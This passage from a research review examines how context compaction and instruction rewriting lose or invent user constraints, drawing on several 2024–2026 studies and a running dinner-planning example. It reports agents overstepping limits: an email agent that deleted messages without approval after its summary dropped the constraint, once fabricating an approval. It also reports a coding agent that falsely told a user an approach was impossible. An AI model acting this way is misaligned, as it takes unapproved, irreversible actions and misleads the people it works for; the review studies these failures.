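A model that fails in a long conversation may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood the request but been misled by earlier text in the conversation. Restating the request in the same conversation fixes only the first problem, while starting a new conversation with a correct merged instruction fixes both. Comparing the two results gives a rough estimate of how much each problem contributes to the failures.

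Misreading accounts for at most about half of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's failure on requests that arrive in pieces, given the advantages that Recap had. It accounts for about two thirds of GPT 5.5's failure on SQL tasks that switch. The difference may be due to progress between 2024 and 2026, but it may equally be due to the task, because a switch is harder to follow than an added detail.

To test the influence of old replies more directly, Li and colleagues took nearly 3,000 finished Sharded conversations, replaced every assistant message before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The user's messages stayed the same, so the model still had to assemble the request from the pieces.

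Average scores rose by only 2.7 points, while splitting the request had lowered them by about 19. The change varied widely by task, with tool-calling scores rising by 22.3 points and Python scores falling by 13.3. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% of failures became successes and 14.7% of successes became failures. In a smaller sample, padding the replacement text to the original length made almost no difference, so the effect came from the content of the old replies rather than their length.

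Old replies can help as well as harm. An earlier draft of a program may contain work worth keeping, while a wrong call to a booking system does not. Huang and colleagues also found that, in real conversations, models often still need the most recent exchange.

Long tasks with tools can also fail when the model uses up its tool calls searching through files. On software repairs, GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero in the conversations that Tack and colleagues built with switches. It often reached its limit of 100 tool calls per message, and fewer than four of those calls ran or edited code. A merged instruction might have shortened the search by stating the current task plainly, but the researchers tested restatement only on SQL.

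Starting a fresh conversation also makes the answer depend entirely on the merged instruction. In the Mediator experiment, the assistant answered the rewritten request alone, so old replies could not mislead it. GPT-4o-mini still scored about ten points lower than with the Concat list in Laban and Hayashi's test of the same four tasks. The rewriter's mistakes probably explain most of that difference. The shortfall was greatest on database queries, where GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 with the Mediator and 92.5 with the full request. A query returns the wrong rows if the instruction omits a single condition or adds one the user never set.

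## How constraints are lost

The faulty dinner instruction left out the ban on booking, but an invented example can't show how often constraints are lost or why. The best measurements come from compaction, because researchers can put a known constraint into a long conversation and check whether the summary still contains it. Retention is the share of constraints that are still in the summary.

A compaction summary also has to record the state of the work, and the conversations in these experiments are hundreds of times longer than the dinner conversation. The loss rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a rewriter would lose constraints from a few short messages. The causes of the losses are more likely to apply to both.

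### An agent that stopped waiting for permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, described an agent that began deleting Yue's emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The agent had reportedly just compacted its context. Wang and colleagues built a controlled version of the incident.

Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete the 460 emails in a mailbox. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The emails totaled about 157,000 tokens and the system compacted the context at 100,000, so the agent had to continue from a summary before it had read all the emails. After compaction, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

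The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, always after compaction, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the constraint. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails. The faulty dinner instruction has the same two errors, leaving out the ban and changing planning to booking.

The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of only 20 summaries with five different phrases. Five of the summaries, and so 25 of the sessions, kept the constraint. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Even without the constraint, the agent usually acted as if it still had it, so someone watching a few sessions could easily have missed the loss.

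Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced deletions to 13 sessions in 100. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Compliance, the share of cases in which the system obeys a constraint, can therefore fall below 100% even when the constraint is kept in the context.

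### Planting constraints in long histories

To test more than one constraint, Wang and colleagues built CONPACT, a test suite with 15 side constraints of five types.

| Type | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never write the user's phone number into a file |
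| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before every answer |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

"Don't book anything until I've seen the list" is an action constraint.

In the standard test, the researchers add one constraint to the user's first message in an unrelated history of about 100,000 tokens. They then have the history summarised, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the summary still states the constraint in any wording. The test uses three kinds of history. A chat history joins about 128 separate WildChat conversations, a tool-use history joins about seven agent sessions, and a research history is a single long session in which the user writes only once. The table shows how often each method keeps the constraint.

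| Method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.0% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 0.0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
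| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt* | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt* | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

*Histories of about 220,000 tokens.

The paper's headline figure, an average retention of 17%, weights every cell in this table equally. Two of the methods don't write a summary, and one of these discards the first message by design. The open-weight summarisers average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%. The 17% is specific to this mix of methods, none of which uses one of today's strongest models.

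Anthropic's prompt asks the summariser for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and the next steps. The prompt from Pi, an open-source coding agent, also has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, which only helps if the summariser finds them. Pi's prompt did better on the tool-use and research histories but worse on chat, where GPT-5.4-mini kept 6.7% of constraints with it and 28.3% without it.

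The chat histories average about 257 user messages, compared with nine in the tool-use histories and one in the research histories. A constraint is probably much easier to find when the user has written almost nothing else. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chat histories are also harder because they are less coherent.

The researchers then tested how losing a constraint affects behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-120b a request to which the constraint applied, such as asking it to email someone, and left it free to reply or call a tool. On the six constraints suited to this test, the model followed the constraint in 73.4% of cases with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. The latter is close to the 27.8% measured when the constraint had never been in the history. Compliance rose to 99.7% when the researchers repeated the constraint after the summary.

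### Length, position, repetition and wording

Summaries of longer histories lose more constraints. Retention reached about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. The summaries themselves grew little. Depending on the model, they averaged about 300 to 670 tokens for the shortest histories and 350 to 860 for the longest, which left less space for each part of a long history.

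Constraints near the end of the history are usually more likely to survive. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt, retention in tool-use histories was 36% for constraints in the first user message, 57% for those in the middle and 80% for those in the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because later constraints are closer to the request for a summary, which comes immediately after the history. They tested this by halving the history to 50,000 tokens, which moves the first message much closer to the request but leaves the last one where it was. Retention rose to 59% at the start and 70% in the middle, but only to 81% at the end. This fits the explanation, although halving the history also removes text that could make the summariser miss an early constraint.

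Repeating a constraint helps, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levels off at around 30. Few users would repeat themselves even ten times, so emphasizing the constraint is more practical. For gpt-oss-120b, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% with Anthropic's prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with Pi's. Adding "For the rest of this session" instead raised it to 18.5% and 36.3%. Using both phrases was little better than using the more effective one.

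Among the types of constraint, preferences tended to survive best and process constraints worst, though the order varied between kinds of history. Even the best combination of constraint type and summariser kept only 36% of constraints, averaged over the three kinds of history.

The user in the dinner conversation states the ban once, without emphasis, after mentioning the two vegans. That does no harm in a conversation that fits on half a page. But if the same conversation began a long session in which an agent also arranged transport and invitations, the agent could easily lose track of the ban.

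### Rules and requests in coding work

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that can run for hours. In one of these, ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Under the rules in the first message, the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation.

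When its context fills up, the agent summarises its work and continues from the summary. Although the agent is explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 by the tenth. The table compares the models by their averages over all summaries.

| Model | Rules missing (out of three) | Summaries missing all three |
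|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The prompt and the surrounding software were the same for all three, so the differences come from the models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed when the researchers triggered compaction earlier and therefore more often, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect that rules were disappearing.

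Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. They used a model to list the user-set constraints that still applied when compaction happened, and it found 269. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge.

How often a constraint was lost depended heavily on its kind. Feature requirements, which describe what to build, were lost 6.2% of the time. Process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, were lost 35.9% of the time, and scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone, were lost 36.8% of the time. The ban on booking resembles both of the kinds that were lost more often, because it tells the assistant to wait for a review and not to book anything in the meantime.

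### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Part of the gap exists because the two studies count different kinds of constraints. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which are part of the task itself, while CONPACT contains only side constraints. The closest equivalents in SWE-chat are process instructions and scope exclusions, and about 64% of those are kept.

CONPACT's constraints are also artificial. A history might open with an instruction to use metric units and then contain no measurements. In a real session, a constraint usually concerns the work in progress, so the user or the agent may return to it. Joining the histories adds to the problem, because a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first of 128 conversations as no longer applying.

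Wang and colleagues ran another test without either of these differences. They took 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports or requests for changes) and used the unbroken coding sessions in which agents worked on those issues. One user, for example, wrote that the agent should "just ignore the runtime errors" about sending tracing information. The best method still kept only 28.6% of these constraints.

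Natural constraints in coherent histories are therefore not enough to bring retention close to 64%. The summariser probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. This test used only open-weight models and the two methods that don't write summaries, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The wide differences between models on ProgramBench also support this explanation. The judges' standards differed too. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same summarisers and judge on both sets of constraints.

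### What a summary has room for

Some loss is unavoidable when a summary is much shorter than the conversation. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on managing very long contexts, gives a simple argument for this that can be applied to the dinner. Suppose two conversations differ only in that one contains the ban on booking, and both lead to the same summary. The next model receives the same text in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the case in which it must wait.

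Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, turn this kind of argument into a theorem. In their model, a summariser reads a history X and writes a message of at most B bits. A question q about the history arrives only afterwards, and a reader must answer it from the message and the question alone. Computer scientists already study this arrangement under the name one-way communication. The paper proves that the smallest message that keeps the error at or below ε has length

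B_min(ε) = R_ε(Π)

where Π is the problem of answering these questions from a single message, and R_ε(Π) is its one-way communication complexity, the shortest message that any method could manage with. Limits that mathematicians have proved for one-way communication therefore apply to summaries too.

Suppose an agent has recorded N items out of U possible ones and must later say whether any given item was among them. To answer every question correctly from a summary of the record, it needs a summary of at least log₂(U choose N) bits. When U is much larger than N, that is roughly the size of the list itself.

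Real summarisers can do much worse than the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses. When they asked it to compact the list, they told it that it would have to say whether particular addresses had been on it. The model was wrong 2% of the time with the full list in its context, and between 50.5% and 55.5% of the time after compaction, which is no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this purpose, would be wrong about a third of the time. The experiment tested one model on one unusual task, so it does not measure how good Claude's summaries are in general.

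These limits don't explain the loss of a single short rule. The ban on booking takes about a dozen tokens, and CONPACT's summaries had hundreds. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a lower bound on the probability of error that makes the difference clearer:

P_error ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log |Y|

Here H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the correct answer Y once the question Q is known, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and the logarithm is base two. The bound applies when the summary has too few bits for the task. For "May I book now?", which has two possible answers, the uncertainty is at most one bit. The right-hand side is then never above zero, so the bound does not imply any errors.

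A summary of a long session must omit something because space is limited, but the limit doesn't determine what is left out. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) describe a summary as "a prediction about the session's future needs". The summariser has to make that prediction before the user makes later requests, such as asking the agent to book a table.

### Why summaries leave out prohibitions

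Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent planning the dinner needs the headcount and the price limit to continue. If the summary omits the ban on booking, the agent can still continue, but not in the way the user wants.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that analyse data and found that most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their working memory. Such an agent needs those values next. On the chat histories, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the summariser's instructions clearly affect what it keeps.

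But most constraints were still missing, and the ProgramBench agents lost rules even though their prompt asked for constraints. Either the summariser's tendency to continue the task outweighs an explicit instruction, or the summariser also tends to miss old constraints. The effect of position in CONPACT suggests that the second is at least part of the cause. Salle and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and none of these experiments tests it in isolation.

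Another explanation is that obeying a prohibition leaves no trace in the work. When a user asks for a warning message in a program, the agent writes the code, tests it and reports that it works, so the requirement appears in many places by the time of compaction. An agent told not to touch a file obeys by leaving it alone, which adds no further mention of the instruction. In the dinner conversation, every restaurant search would include the headcount and the price limit, but none would mention the ban as long as the assistant obeyed it.

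The sixfold difference between feature requirements and process instructions in SWE-chat fits this explanation. Woolford and Suzuki report that other researchers have also found that constraints forbidding an action decay faster than those requiring one. But these comparisons don't prove the explanation, because the kinds of constraint also differ in other ways. A feature requirement may be longer or more specific, and it is more obviously important to the task.

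The GitHub test gives more direct evidence that traces matter. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5% of the natural constraints but at most 0.4% of the planted ones. This method selects turns only by how recent they are, and the original instruction was usually far back in the history. Wang and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes repeated a natural constraint while working, which put it back into the recent turns.

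A constraint may also be missing because it was never in the summariser's input. Woolford and Suzuki examined a session in which a coding agent had found a way to do exactly what the user asked, but had stated its decision to use it only in its reasoning, which Pi does not pass to the summariser. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session without compaction, the agent kept to its original plan in all 15 runs.

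### How losses build up

In most agents, each new summary replaces the previous one, and the summariser reads the old summary instead of the original conversation. A constraint missing from the old summary is therefore lost permanently unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere, such as in a file. Tirmazi and colleagues conclude that a single compaction is the best case for the agent, but they leave open how quickly errors grow after that.

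On ProgramBench, the number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first summary to 1.93 by the tenth, 2.41 by the fifteenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. These figures probably overstate the rise within a single run, because the later ones come mainly from the models that compact most often, which also drop the most rules. At the lowest compaction threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run on average across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28.

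The first ProgramBench summary keeps about 69% of the rules. If each later summary kept the same share of the remaining rules, fewer than 3% would be left after ten summaries (0.69¹⁰), but about 36% actually remain. Perhaps a rule that gets into one summary is easier to carry into the next because it is then part of a short document instead of one sentence in a long history.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, followed the same constraints through repeated summaries, which avoids comparing different models. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation. Each decision differed from the usual choice, for example by allowing seven retries instead of three. Claude summarised the conversation and, after more work, summarised the result again.

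| Summaries | Total compression | Fully kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 times | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Two | 17 times | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Three | 31 times | 46% | 1% | 53% |

Here the losses grew faster than they would have at a constant rate, since keeping 91% per round would have left 75% after three. Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors accelerate this way when a system cannot recover what it has discarded. But the compression also increased with every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of summarising repeatedly from that of summarising more severely.

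The partly kept constraints suggest how a constraint might be lost gradually. A first summary of the dinner conversation could say, "The user wants to see a list before booking and has now seen one." This is accurate, but it no longer makes clear that the user still has to approve a new list. A second summary could shorten it to "The user has seen the list", which would give an agent no reason to wait before booking.

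When Zahn and Chana asked Claude about facts that a summary had dropped, it replied that it didn't have the information. But nobody asks about a forgotten constraint, so Claude went back to the usual choice, such as three retries, and gave no sign that anything was missing.

### Whether the agent then breaks the rule

A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have obeyed it and has a chance to break it. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the latest summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). Each case is one rule after one compaction, and the researchers excluded runs in which the agent had already broken a rule before the first compaction. The difference could easily be due to chance.

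Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In 10 of them, it did so before any compaction, so a lost rule can't have been the cause. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking a rule could even lead to its loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). This difference isn't statistically clear either. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant, so losing them did no visible harm.

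The inbox agent was in a much riskier position because its user had asked about deleting emails, it had a tool that deleted them without a further check, and the next message was an instruction to keep going.

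## How constraints are invented

A merged instruction can also contain conditions that the user never set. The faulty dinner instruction included a private room because the assistant had offered one. A rewriter may also fill in a typical value where the user gave none, turn a loose preference into a requirement, or keep an old value alongside the one that replaced it.

### The assistant's suggestion becomes the user's wish

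In the RECAP example where the user switches from Italian to Mexican food, the planner's searches for pizza and pasta come entirely from a question the assistant asked and the user never answered. Mitra and colleagues give the correct reading as "search for a Mexican restaurant". A rewriter is given the same transcript and could repeat the planner's mistake.

The best measurements of this error come from software that stores facts about users for later conversations. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems on long conversations that language models had written for 20 invented users. They planted false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. In one illustration of a memory error, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

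The table shows how often each system stored the details it should have, and how often it stored the planted ones. The shorter conversations average about 160,000 tokens per user. The longer ones reach a million because the researchers added irrelevant dialogue.

| System | Shorter: true details | Shorter: false details | Longer: true details | Longer: false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 3% | 12% |
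| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 44% | 2% | 12% |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 6% | 15% |
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 82% | 71% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 53% | 63% |

Only MemOS stored true details more often than false ones. The systems that kept out most false details in the longer conversations did so by storing almost nothing. The comparison is rough, because Mem0 scores 65% for true details in the shorter conversations when the scoring gives partial credit and more weight to important details. Still, these systems were poor at separating what the user had said from what the assistant had said about the user.

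Language models also mix up speakers when they summarise conversations. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compared GPT-4 and a smaller language model, Alpaca-13B, with BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. Of the two language models' errors about who or what a statement refers to, 58% credited a statement to the wrong source, compared with 5% of BART's. BART's errors were mostly misread pronouns or nouns.

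### A gap filled with a typical value

The user planning the team dinner said that a restaurant 40 minutes away was too far, but didn't say where they would be travelling from. A rewriter could easily write "less than 40 minutes from the office". That is a reasonable guess, but the team may work from home or be meeting in another city.

Ferracane and colleagues call this kind of guess a circumstantial inference, meaning the conversation makes it plausible but doesn't directly support it. In one of their dialogues, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, which would explain the word "Honey", but nobody in the dialogue says she is.

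Two linguists marked the unsupported or distorted parts of the summaries, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one error. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by the two language models but only 1% of those by BART, an older model that made many other mistakes.

Ferracane and colleagues relate these inferences to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as they need to and no more. Two speakers leave out what they both already know, so an outsider has to infer it. This is a weaker justification for guessing in a conversation with an assistant, because the dinner user and the assistant may share almost no background, unlike Cameron and Peyton, who know how they are related. The user also may not have decided on the missing detail.

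### A loose remark hardened into a requirement

Suppose the dinner user had added, "It would be nice to sit outside." If the rewriter drops "it would be nice" and asks for "a restaurant with outdoor seating," it turns a preference into a requirement, which in March might rule out most of the city's restaurants. *U-Define* (2026), which studied how people plan with language models, reports better outcomes when users could set both strict rules and softer preferences.

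A request for information can turn into a request for a booking in the same way. In the RECAP example, the planner booked a hotel although the user only wanted information. The assistant had asked whether the user preferred luxury or budget hotels, and the user had said they were looking for something mid-range. "Mid-range" belongs in the merged instruction because the user said it, but it describes the hotels the user wants to read about. The answer sounds like it came from someone who wants a room, which may have contributed to the mistake.

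Mitra and colleagues also give an example in which the rewriter introduced the error. A user who wants to make sushi says, when asked about raw fish, that they would need better knife skills for that. They then agree to vegetarian fillings, so the knife skills no longer matter. The output of the rewriter prompted only to summarise still mentioned an interest in improving them, and the resulting plan included practising knife skills.

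Companies face a similar problem when they interview staff to find out what new software should do. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract requirements from 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. The interviews lasted about an hour each and were mostly about work the company might automate. One researcher listed the requirements that people had explicitly stated, and experts at the company checked the list.

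The researchers tested Claude at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At the best setting, Claude found every requirement on the list (100% recall), and 73% of the requirements it extracted were correct (precision). This result is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the setting using the same interviews. At the other three, precision ranged from 41% to 64% and recall from 94% to 100%. Claude therefore added requirements more often than it missed them.

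About two thirds of the false requirements came from people describing manual work. For example, someone said that reviewing performance data by hand could be time-consuming, and Claude recorded a request to automate it, although the prompt included an instruction not to infer requirements from such descriptions. Another 17% came from mentions of automation that already existed.

The remaining 17% came from people seeking confirmation. One speaker said that a process "is now automated, right?", and Claude recorded that the speaker wanted it automated. This is very weak evidence of a general problem, because Claude extracted 22 requirements at the best setting and about six were false, so the 17% is probably a single case.

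A rewriter could easily make this error in the dinner conversation, though. If the user asked, "The first place has parking, right?", it could add "with parking" to the instruction. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest removing or neutralising phrases such as "right?" before extracting requirements. That could backfire here, because removing "right?" turns the user's question into a claim that the restaurant has parking. The question "You'll wait for my approval, right?", however, does express a real constraint.

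Hardening can also change how long a condition lasts. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which the user planned to return to a software framework and unify the code later, but needed a way around it that day. The assistant agreed and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which turned the work the user had postponed into something to avoid. This is one anecdote from Bensen's own work, but the same mistake could happen with the dinner request. "Don't book anything until I've seen the list" could become "The user doesn't want a reservation", which would stop an agent from booking even after the user approved.

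### A replaced value kept alongside the new one

In the restaurant example, the planner also kept the search for an Italian restaurant after the user had switched to Mexican food, but that constraint was stale rather than invented.

Combining an old value with a new one can still produce a condition that the user never set. When the user planning the dinner changes 12 people to 15, a rewriter might write "12 to 15 people". The user gave both numbers but never asked for a range, and a restaurant that can seat only 13 would now appear to fit. Similarly, someone who replaces Italian food with Mexican hasn't asked for a restaurant that serves both.

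The risk seems to grow with the number of constraints. Varshney and Yadav cite a test by Zhu in which a model with eight billion parameters kept following withdrawn constraints, and a measure of this tendency rose from 0.01 to 0.40 as the number of constraints increased. In their own work, training a model on single messages to obey constraints more reliably also made it more likely to follow withdrawn ones. The rate rose only slightly on their main test, from 13.0% to 16.4%, but it also rose on a second test.

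### How often models add constraints

Invented constraints are less well measured than lost ones. Researchers can measure loss by planting constraints in a dialogue and checking which ones are missing from the output. This usually doesn't work for invention, because nobody knows in advance what a model will add, so someone has to trace every condition in the output back to the dialogue. The planted details in HaluMem avoid this problem, but they cover only one of the four routes.

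There are few figures for rewriters. In the earlier one from Jo and colleagues, 16.5% of the names, dates and similar items in a 2019 model's rewrites didn't belong there.

Newer work on summaries suggests that additions and distortions are still common. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3-70B, a model from 2024, wrote of conversations between a person and an assistant. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, counting changes in meaning and order as well as additions. The model often added material at the end of a summary, where it tended to finish with a comment of its own.

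This percentage overstates the problem for merged instructions. Many of the summaries presented the user's answers to clarifying questions as part of the original request. In one example, a user asks for fun shows, turns down a Netflix suggestion and only then says that they have Peacock, another streaming service. In the summary, the user asked for shows on Peacock. Ramnath and colleagues count this as an error because it misrepresents the order of events, but a merged instruction should combine the request and the later detail in this way.

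Research on running software in data centres gives more direct figures. An operator describes in plain language where a program should run, and a model turns the description into formal constraints, such as a minimum amount of storage. *Intent Engine* (2026) measured how often the output contained constraints that the request didn't support. Over 716 requests, the rate was 0.30 with a plain prompt and 0.008 with a system built for the task.

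*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) also distinguishes inventing a requirement from giving a real requirement an unsupported value. In one case, a model chose the correct machine but gave its memory use as 18%, which was its storage use, instead of 34.27%. The combined rate of both errors was about 1% in the best configurations of the small models tested.

Models can therefore avoid most invented constraints when a request is short and developers have defined the permitted kinds of constraint. Neither condition holds for an open-ended conversation. The short requests also contain no assistant replies, so an assistant's suggestions can't get mixed in with the user's.

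### Assumptions in rewrites of real prompts

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, examined the assumptions models make when they rewrite prompts. They started with nearly 5,000 WildChat conversations about software, writing, technology and mathematics. In each, they found a message in which the user seemed dissatisfied, and then the earlier prompt that had led to the disappointing reply.

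A rewriter received that prompt and the conversation before it, and judged whether the prompt needed changing. If so, it wrote a better version that kept the user's intent and included all relevant information. It also had to list any assumptions that went beyond the conversation. A chatbot then answered the new prompt with the earlier conversation in its context, and GPT-4o compared the new reply with the original one.

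When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new replies won 79.6% of the comparisons and lost 19.1%. The new replies won only 36.5% when Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, did both jobs, and 58.9% when Llama-3-8B rewrote the prompts and GPT-4o answered them.

These win rates overstate the effect of rewriting. The original replies came from the logged conversations, so the comparison also reflects which model wrote the new ones. The study did not test GPT-4o on the original prompts. It also included only prompts whose first reply had disappointed the user, so a second attempt at the same prompt might have won fairly often too.

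The researchers checked 100 of the rewrites themselves. They judged that 74% strongly preserved the user's intent, 21% somewhat preserved it and 5% did worse. They found assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations. They considered these assumptions "very" plausible in 65% of the 74 conversations and less plausible in the other 35%, or about 26 conversations.

There was no clear connection between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new reply was better. Some winning rewrites assumed that the user wanted a step-by-step guide or wanted a story to continue in the same style, while some losing rewrites assumed that the user had Excel 2016 or wanted results in a particular data format. The losing examples about software tend to be more specific, but these are only a few selected cases. The researchers also found that rewrites that preserved the intent mostly improved a prompt's structure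 or made it more concise, without adding information.

Rewriting worked better in longer conversations for four of the five models. GPT-4o's win rate was 78.3% in conversations of fewer than five turns and 83.0% in longer ones, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 68.2% to 81.2%. The win rate of Ministral-3B, the smallest model, fell from 43.9% to 39.3%.

Sarkar and colleagues explain that a longer conversation tells the rewriter more about what the user wants, and they recommend that a model ask a question early instead of guessing. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report whether rewriters made fewer assumptions in longer conversations, which would test it more directly. The original replies may also have been worse in the longer conversations, and so easier to beat.

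### When a default becomes an invented constraint

A rewriter has to make some assumptions to be useful. The dinner user never said that the restaurant had to be open or that the team should sit together, and would be annoyed if the assistant asked. Assumptions like these need no special treatment because hardly anyone would want the opposite.

Asking about everything else isn't a complete solution either, because models often ask the wrong questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested how well models help simulated users work out which item they want. The larger models asked too little and did too much work on their own while the task was still underspecified. Yet in 20% of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm preferences they had already clearly stated.

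A model can instead make the assumption and label it. In a second step, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude suggest requirements nobody had stated and give a reason for each. Two experts at the company rated 104 of these suggestions, and on average they thought 75% would save time. They often found the technical details lacking, so the suggestions were only starting points for discussion.

The speaker complained about reviewing performance data by hand but did not ask to automate it, so recording the complaint as a request for automation was an error. Sivakumar and colleagues note that the same idea could have been useful as a suggestion.

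A default becomes an invented constraint when the next model can't tell it apart from the user's own conditions and rejects options that don't meet it. For example, if the user hasn't chosen a day, "Find a restaurant for a Thursday or Friday" is an invented constraint. The rewriter could instead write "The user hasn't chosen a day, so start with Thursdays and Fridays," which still lets the next model offer a Tuesday, or it could mark the day as open.

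Labeling an assumption doesn't always make it safe. Ferracane and colleagues point out that guessing a family relationship matters less than inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. In the dinner example, a rewriter should never assume permission to book. Even if the instruction said "assuming the user is happy to go ahead", an agent might make the reservation before the user could object.

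### What the user can notice

An invented constraint is usually harder to notice in the results than a lost one. Let S(D) be the set of restaurants that meet every constraint in D. If the rewriter loses constraint c, the agent searches a set that is at least as large:

S(D) ⊆ S(D \ {c})

Some of the results may then break the missing constraint, and the user can see that a restaurant costs 70 dollars a head or has nothing for vegans. If the rewriter instead invents constraint c, the set can only shrink or stay the same:

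S(D ∪ {c}) ⊆ S(D)

If the merged instruction requires a private room the user never asked for, every restaurant the agent finds still meets all of the user's real conditions. The user therefore has no reason to think about the suitable restaurants missing from the list.

| Error in the dinner instruction | What the user is likely to notice |
|---|---|
| Private room required | Perhaps that every place on the list has one, but not which places the agent excluded |
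| Distance measured from the office | Nothing, unless the list says where the journey starts |
| Outdoor seating required | A short list, with no obvious reason for it |
| "12 to 15 people" | A restaurant that turns out to be too small for 15 |
| Booking instead of planning | A confirmation, after the agent has already booked |

The set argument covers conditions on the result, not actions such as making a booking. An unwanted booking is easy to notice, but the user may lose a deposit by cancelling it.

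An invented constraint can also rule out every restaurant. The user would notice that, but might blame the wrong condition. Someone who hears that nothing is available for under 50 dollars might raise the limit to 70, when the obstacle was a requirement for a private room, which they had never asked for.

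## Checking the merged instruction against the dialogue

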